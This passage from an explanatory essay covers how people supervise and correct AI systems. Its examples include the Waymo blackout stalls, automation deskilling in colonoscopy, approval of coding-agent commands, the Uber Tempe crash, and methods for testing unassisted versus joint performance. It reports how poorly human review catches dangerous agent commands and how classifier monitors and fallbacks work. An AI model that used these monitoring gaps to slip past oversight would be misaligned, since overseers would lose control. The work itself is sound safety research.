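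If r stays the same after the test, a buyer who needs 98% success has only one reason to prefer the system with p = 0.90, which is that it needs 300 fewer repairs per 1,000 tasks. The objection therefore depends on whether people will keep repairing failures as well as they did in the test.

Staff turnover can lower the recovery rate, r. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after the tool's launch would handle wrong scores as well as those who had learned the job without it. Experienced people can also lose skills they rarely use. Each 10-point drop in r lowers joint success by 4 points if p is 0.60, but by only 1 point if p is 0.90.

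People can repair a failure only if it develops slowly enough for them to respond. A car that can't handle a junction by itself can wait for a remote agent's answer. But an agent who needs five seconds to respond, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 67 metres, can't prevent a crash that develops in one second. For such failures r is close to 0, and joint performance is little better than the car's own.

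The effect of scale depends on how many repairs the staff can attempt. Suppose each team's staff can attempt 400 a day, and each system in the earlier table handles 1,000 tasks a day. The staff can attend to every failure, and both teams score 98%. If the work doubles to 2,000 tasks with the same staff, the stronger system fails on 200 and its team still scores 98%. The weaker system fails on 800, so its staff can attend to only half of the failures and the team's score drops to 79%.

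Workload can suddenly become a problem, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the reply. For the first few hours, this caused no notable problems. From about 5 pm, requests came in much faster than usual, replies took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

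Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's two-minute definition. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at first declined to give the regulator the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number voluntarily three weeks later.

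The figures do not show that the cars handled dark traffic lights badly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo notes that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

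The case shows that a team's performance under normal workload can be a poor guide to how it will perform when many cars need help at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the company was much smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests.

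## Whether people remain able to correct the system

A team loses more from a fall in its recovery rate when the system is weaker. To repair a failure, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act in time.

Suppose a self-driving test car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) when an obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead. Hard braking stops the car in about 22 metres, so the safety driver must start braking within 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds. The times below are invented but plausible for someone who is watching the road.

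| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the obstacle | 0.5 |
| Understand that the car is not slowing down | 0.5 |
| Decide to brake | 0.3 |
| Move a foot and press the pedal | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.6 |

The driver stops the car with 0.3 seconds to spare. If the same driver is checking a screen for one second when the obstacle appears, the driver starts braking after 2.6 seconds and hits the obstacle at about 36 mph, despite being equally capable in both cases.

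It is hard for drivers to work out faster whether they need to intervene, because the car may be about to brake by itself and waiting to find out uses up the remaining time. The robot supervisors in the Q-OIL study tended to wait until progress had stalled before intervening, which does little harm when a gripper is stuck but is too slow for a car. People can also fail when they have plenty of time. A programmer can take all day to check a command and still not realise that it will delete the wrong files.

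### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people the hardest parts of a job and takes away the practice that prepared them for those parts. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

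Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

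The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Watching the system is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

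Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The first operators had learned to run the plant by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

The paper contains little direct evidence that automation causes skill loss. The plant studies it cites compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, rather than the same people before and after automation. Recent studies in medicine come closer to a before-and-after comparison.

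### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers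 adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The AI may not have caused the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The study has no data on how long doctors searched. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops, as expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

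Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. Both rates would fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors had become worse at working without AI, and that earlier trials may therefore have overestimated the benefit of AI.

Even if the AI caused the drop, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively on days without AI because they were used to having suspicious spots marked for them. Such a lapse in attention might disappear quickly.

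Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

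| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also learning throughout the study, which could hide a loss. The trial didn't count smaller polyps, so it would have missed a decline in finding them.

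Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was temporary, since doctors there were still using AI on other days. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura's team, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring, but three years of extra experience could have offset a loss of skill.

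*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The evidence is therefore limited and mixed. None of these studies tests the situation that worried Bainbridge most, because the doctors still steered the instrument and searched the bowel themselves.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Programmers who use coding agents have given up more of the manual work. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval.

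According to a Blockchain News summary of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and instead watched for signs of trouble, which is not necessarily a worse way to supervise.

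According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users who had always wanted the agent to act more independently but took time to find the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early. Neither number measures how many harmful actions users missed.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. The rate could be this high even if users are careful, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a careful user and a careless user each reject 30, so both approve 97%. The careful user rejects all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently, while the careless user rejects 30 at random and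 will usually approve all 10 dangerous ones.

Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands are dangerous. In a test by Anthropic that met this condition, users stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software site Hyrax. People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model trained to identify dangerous commands, stopped 89%.

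The decline during a session fits Bainbridge's account of failing attention, but someone who has just seen 50 harmless requests also has some reason to expect the next to be harmless. Testers may be less careful than programmers whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, a rate of 13.6% is so low that permission requests are a poor safeguard on their own.

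People paid more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole job, while a single command may make little sense out of context. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they find errors.

### The crash in Tempe

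On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
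|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
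| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator turned the wheel. The software had detected the pedestrian early enough but never classified her correctly. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not predict her path. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

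The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where the phone was, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

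The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's decisions. Several of these made the car's safety depend on the operator:

- The software held back emergency braking for one second to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator was supposed to act during that second but got no alert when it began.
- If braking within the software's limits could not prevent a collision, the car only slowed gradually. It did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.
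- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other.
- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. The remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road.
- Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

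The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The operator therefore had to notice the danger before the software identified it, with no indication that the software's predictions were wrong. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. It is easy to stop watching after a long record without serious trouble.

Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the year before the crash, even though it usually checked recordings only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB treats prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Still, one crash can't show how often operators stop paying attention, and this operator was watching television, which is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander.

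### Countermeasures

The best-supported remedy for fast failures is to stop relying on a person's reactions. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own safety systems on, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Without any response from the driver, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 versions and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results could be worse. Uber later kept these systems on during tests, which required changes to its radar frequencies and rules for which system controlled the brakes.

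An earlier alert would also have helped. Volvo's system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact. At that speed, the car had to start braking hard about 1.1 seconds before the expected impact to stop in time, so the operator would have had about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. That is possible but tight. More sensitive systems warn earlier but cause more false alarms, and people may learn to ignore the alerts. Bainbridge recommended automatic responses for failures that develop within seconds, and argued that a plant should not be built if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

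Anthropic has made a similar change by letting its classifier approve most actions. In its test, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. If people had reviewed those and caught 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 more, although the commands the classifier missed may also be the hardest for people to recognise. Anthropic reports that business users of automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, but more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

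People still have to judge some of the difficult cases. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who has not reviewed commands for hours then has to judge them in a session where the classifier has already blocked several actions, much as Bainbridge described.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift to preserve skills, but regular practice without the AI may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their unassisted detection rate fell anyway. If the AI caused the drop, that much practice did not prevent it. No trial has compared different amounts of practice. Working without the AI also gives worse results when the AI helps, as it did for the less experienced doctors in Norway.

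Simulators let people practise rare failures without putting anyone at risk. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but people need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Neither can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general problem-solving.

Employers could also insert test cases into normal work, such as a harmless command that looks dangerous. This would show whether people are still checking and give them outcome feedback when they miss one. Anthropic's test used dangerous commands to measure people's performance, but not to improve it. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. They may then do all the work themselves and also check the computer. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, this led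 to worse results than working without the computer's help. Telling people straight away that a case was a test might limit the damage, but the tests would still take their time.

After the crash, Uber also put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two. A new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent the recording to a supervisor. The NTSB considered these changes an improvement but did not measure their effect on operators' attention. If people can watch an uneventful display attentively for only about half an hour, two hours without a break is still too long. A second operator roughly doubles the staff needed for each car, and Uber had switched to a single operator partly so that it could run more cars.

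Arithmetic supports limits on how many systems one person supervises more clearly than experiments do. Someone who watches four screens in turn for two seconds each doesn't see each screen for six seconds at a time. In the Tempe crash, 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection of the pedestrian and the impact. A reliable alarm lets one person supervise more systems, but not if too many need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

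## Tests that separate the system's performance from the team's

Separating the AI's performance from the team's takes four test conditions with the same cases in each: the person alone, the AI alone, both together, and both together when the person is busy, new to the job or slow to respond. A trial of the two together on a quiet day doesn't show what the AI does without help or what happens when its supervisor is overloaded.

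The table gives invented results for the drone software and 1,000 objects. In the last row, the analyst also has to watch a second video feed.

| Condition | Correct | Software's errors fixed | Software's correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 76% | | |
| Software alone | 80% | | |
| Both, one feed | 92% | 150 of 200 | 30 of 800 |
| Both, two feeds | 79% | 60 of 200 | 70 of 800 |

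With one feed, the team scores 16 points more than the analyst alone, which is the analyst's gain from using the software. The team also scores 12 points more than the software alone, so the synergy is positive and the analyst is worth keeping. The software alone makes 200 errors per 1,000 objects, so the team's score depends on someone catching them.

The second feed cuts the recovery rate from 75% to 30% and the team's score from 92% to 79%, slightly below the software's own score. But it would be unfair to compare that 79% with the 76% scored by an analyst who had only one feed to watch. To learn whether the software helps busy analysts, testers would also have to measure how busy analysts score without it.

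Analysts remember objects they have judged, so the same analyst can't judge an object in every condition. Testers can divide analysts into groups and rotate the objects, so that each object appears in every condition but no analyst sees it twice. With robots, testers can match conditions by using the same starting positions, as Ankile and colleagues did in their blinded test rounds.

The cases should also resemble the intended use. In their minefield simulation, Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the map but kept the density of mines the same. This seemingly harmless change greatly altered how well some ways of dividing the work performed compared with others.

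### Comparing the team with both alternatives

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue that a joint workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. The data cover six settings and 8,723 judgments. They scored each judgment as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 otherwise.

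In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians without it but lower than the AI alone. In one melanoma setting, for example, AI support raised clinicians' average score by 0.084 but left it 0.021 below the AI's. Two of the six gains from AI support could be due to chance.

A coding benchmark gave the opposite result. The AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tests, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. Its tasks were chosen to suit human-AI collaboration, so the results show that large synergy is possible but not that it is usual.

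After release, an employer sees only the joint result, and finding the others means repeating work. Khosravi and Huo propose repeating a random sample of tasks without the AI or without the person. To compare the team with the AI alone, each task gets the score

T − m − (R / q)(Y − m)

where T is the team's result, m is a prediction of the AI's result, and Y is its actual result in a repeat. R is 1 if the task is repeated and 0 if not, and q is the chance of repeating it. Suppose the team succeeds (T = 1), m is 0.6, the AI would fail (Y = 0), and q is 20%. The score is 3.4 if the task is repeated and 0.4 if it isn't, which averages to 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1, the true difference. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

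The method repeats tasks more often when the missing result is hard to predict or the comparison is close, and less often when repeats are expensive. A repeat that costs four times as much happens half as often. In 77% of simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the method correctly showed that the team beat both alternatives, compared with 65% for a standard method. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method, at 39% compared with 44%.

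### When it is dangerous to let the AI fail

Testers can use a simulator to find out whether a car would brake for a pedestrian, because no one is hurt if it doesn't. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated car crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every object, so the test left out errors in perception.

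The result also depends on how the simulated people behave. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill when it loses its connection, followed by a car with a human driver. The cars collided in 86% of the selected scenarios if the driver behind took 2.5 seconds to react, but in about 10% under another set of assumptions.

On a closed site, engineers can test a real car with real sensors and a foam pedestrian. This gets the physics right, but they can stage only the situations they think of, and each run takes time to set up.

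In silent running, also called shadow mode, the AI processes live data, and testers log its outputs without showing them to anyone who could act on them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a test in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see the AI's findings, and the evaluators reviewed them afterwards to choose settings and prepare safety documents.

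A silent test gives results for the person alone and the AI alone on the same patients. It also reveals practical faults, such as missing inputs or too many alerts. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't directly establish whether an AI saves pathologists work or time. That requires a trial in which they see its output. There is also no agreed way to run a silent test. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that terms and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance.

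The human's decisions can distort the comparison. If a radiologist clears an X-ray that the AI would have flagged, the patient may get no further scan, and a cancer the AI found could count as a false alarm. Silent running is also less informative for systems that act. When driving software silently plans a left turn and the human goes straight on, the software's next input comes from the road the human chose, so the test shows individual decisions but not how one error leads to another.

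### Replaying a takeover

To estimate what a car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over, Waymo uses a replay, which Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe step by step:

1. The simulator gives the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration at the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
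2. It checks whether this path overlaps the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it does, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces the recorded path. For example, a driver behind may have kept going only because the safety driver did, and would have braked if the car had.
4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them from January 2019 to September 2020. They had 20 actual contacts, one of them without a safety driver. In the simulated replays, the cars had another 27 contacts that safety drivers had prevented. Waymo reports the total of 47 as 18 actual and 29 simulated. It counts two of the actual contacts as simulated because they happened after a safety driver took over and would have been worse without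 the takeover.

With safety drivers on board, the cars therefore had 19 contacts, and would have had an estimated 46 if nobody had taken over. This implies a recovery rate of 59%. In at least 13 of the 19, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which a safety driver can seldom prevent. None of the 47 contacts seemed likely to cause severe injuries, but five of the eight serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated, so a count of actual crashes would have missed them.

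These figures depend on several assumptions. Waymo replayed each takeover with the software version that was driving at the time, because later versions had been improved using the same takeovers and testing them would have overstated performance, so the results describe the software of 2019. The recorded sensor data come from the path the safety driver took, so they become less accurate as the simulated path moves away from it.

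The model of other road users also gives only one response to each situation. Suppose the simulated driver brakes in time in each of ten similar near misses, but one real driver in ten would brake too late. The replay then shows no contacts where one would be expected. Waymo's models are proprietary, and Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise states that neither simulation nor road driving alone is enough to decide whether a system is ready.

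### Why the number of interventions misleads

Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. At least 27 did, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles on average. The total includes every switch out of automated mode. Treating each takeover as a prevented crash would overestimate the danger about a thousandfold.

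The number of interventions also depends on the safety driver and the road. Suppose a car would crash five times in 10,000 miles without help. A cautious safety driver intervenes 60 times and prevents all five crashes. A relaxed one intervenes eight times and prevents four. Judged by number of interventions, the car looks more than seven times better with the relaxed driver, even though it crashes once. On an empty motorway, the same car might need no interventions.

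Counting rules also matter. From 2014, California required companies testing driverless cars to report "disengagements" to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The last of these reports cover more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also leave out commercial driverless service, which runs under a different permit.

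Official descriptions of a disengagement differ. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines it as switching off automated mode because the technology failed or safety required it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any switch out of automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the broader description would report many more disengagements with the same car. The DMV dropped disengagement reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety.

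The new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, require several separate measures instead. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies must submit monthly reports of each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Reporting starts 120 days after the rules take effect, or in late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption. Companies must report these failures even when a simulated replay of the takeover suggests they were harmless.

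Companies must also report crashes, miles driven, sudden hard braking during tests, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it. These reports are more useful than a single count, but companies still have to decide, for example, whether it is a malfunction when software in perfect working order misjudges a cyclist. Human help can also still go uncounted, because a stop does not count as an immobilization if a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again.

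### Sorting interventions

Interventions are more informative when reviewers sort them by whether they were needed. Before the test, the testers write down what counts as a failure. Reviewers then put each intervention in one of these categories:

| Category | Meaning | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The system would have failed | Counts as a failure in unassisted performance |
| Precautionary | The system would have coped, but the person had good reason to doubt it | Counts towards workload |
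| Mistaken | The system would have coped, and the person had no good reason to step in or made things worse | Counts towards workload and shows a need for better training or displays |

Two reviewers should work separately, without knowing which version of the system they are judging. They first watch the recording only up to the takeover, to judge whether the person had good reason to act. Then they watch the rest and any replay. If they can't tell what would have happened without the intervention, the safe choice is to count it as necessary.

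*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) recommends judging whether a takeover succeeded by how the car moves afterwards, because the driver's first input shows only that the intervention has begun. It also warns that a falling time to collision does not prove that a crash is unavoidable. That measure assumes constant speeds, but braking changes them.

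Testers should report how often the reviewers agree. If each reviewer calls 20% of interventions necessary, 60% precautionary and 20% mistaken, they would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 44% of cases. If they actually agree on 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.68, which is decent but leaves 18 disputed cases in every 100. A third reviewer can settle these, but testers should also publish the failure rate with a disputed case counted as necessary whenever either of the first two reviewers called it necessary.

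### How many clean runs are enough

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. So 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

In a test of the system alone, a run counts as a failure if it would have failed without the operator's intervention. Suppose the operator intervened in six of 300 runs and the other 294 succeeded. The upper bound on the system's failure rate is about 1% if the six runs are counted as successes or left out, about 4% if all six interventions were necessary, and 2.1% if reviewers find that only two were.

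The runs also have to be independent and typical of the intended use. Inserting the same pen from the same position 300 times is closer to repeating one run than to doing 300 independent runs.

California's rules require 50,000 test miles with a driver on board before an ordinary car can be tested without one. Even if the driver never had to intervene, those miles would support only a claim of fewer than one crash per 17,000 miles. *TeraSim* reports that the average human driver crashes about once in 540,000 miles. Showing that a car is at least that safe would take about 1.6 million crash-free miles, so a company also needs other evidence, such as simulation.

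### A release rule

A single overall score would let good teamwork make up for weak software, so a release rule needs separate thresholds for unassisted performance, joint performance and workload. The table applies such a rule to the drone software, assuming that an analyst sees 125 objects an hour on each feed. The figures in brackets are 95% lower bounds, which have to clear the threshold.

| Measure | Threshold | Result | Passed? |
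|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | At least 75% | 80% (77.9%) | Yes |
| Both, one feed | At least 90% | 92% (90.6%) | Yes |
| Both, two feeds | At least 85% | 79% (76.9%) | No |
| Software errors per analyst per hour | At most 30 | 25 with one feed, 50 with two | With one feed only |

The army could release the software for analysts with one feed and forbid its use with two. As Khosravi and Huo show for their two comparisons, requiring every bound to pass keeps the risk of a wrong release at or below 5%, because a wrong release can happen only if the system passes a test it should fail.

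The formula for masking gives the minimum accuracy the software needs on its own. If planners expect busy analysts to fix 50% of errors and spoil 2% of correct answers, the software must be right at least 73% of the time for the team to reach 85%. The test showed that these expectations were too optimistic. At the rates measured with two feeds, the software would have to be right about 90% of the time.

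Aurora has published separate figures of this kind for its trucks. *Preparing for Driverless Operations* put the evidence for their safety at 97% complete at the end of October 2024, and reported that over 80% of loads between Dallas and Houston needed no on-site support. Aurora expected about 90% at launch and never 100%, because some problems, such as blown tyres, need someone on site. Neither figure is an unassisted success rate, since the first measures how complete the safety evidence is and the second can include loads that received remote help.

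These tests mainly take people's time, since three of the four conditions need participants. If a programming task takes four hours, 100 tasks in three conditions take 1,200 hours. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, suggest testing the AI alone for basic screening, with simulated people for quick comparisons of designs, and with real participants for systems close to release. They accept that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias. Simulated people are therefore least suitable for the condition in which the person is tired or busy.

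Developers shouldn't set the thresholds alone, because lower thresholds let them sell sooner. They should still have a say, because they know how the system fails and outsiders may demand something nobody can test, such as proof of fewer than one failure in a million runs. The people who will do the work could sensibly set the limit on workload, and whoever is accountable for any harm could set the limit on joint failures. Independent testers can then calculate what the AI must achieve alone. All of them should commit to their numbers before they see any results.

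The California DMV recognises no single safety standard for automated driving. Each company that wants to test without a driver must explain which standards it used and why its evidence is sufficient, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review the argument. Before April 2026 the state could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly. Now it can also respond to a partial failure by limiting a company's fleet, area or hours, or by putting a test driver back in the car.
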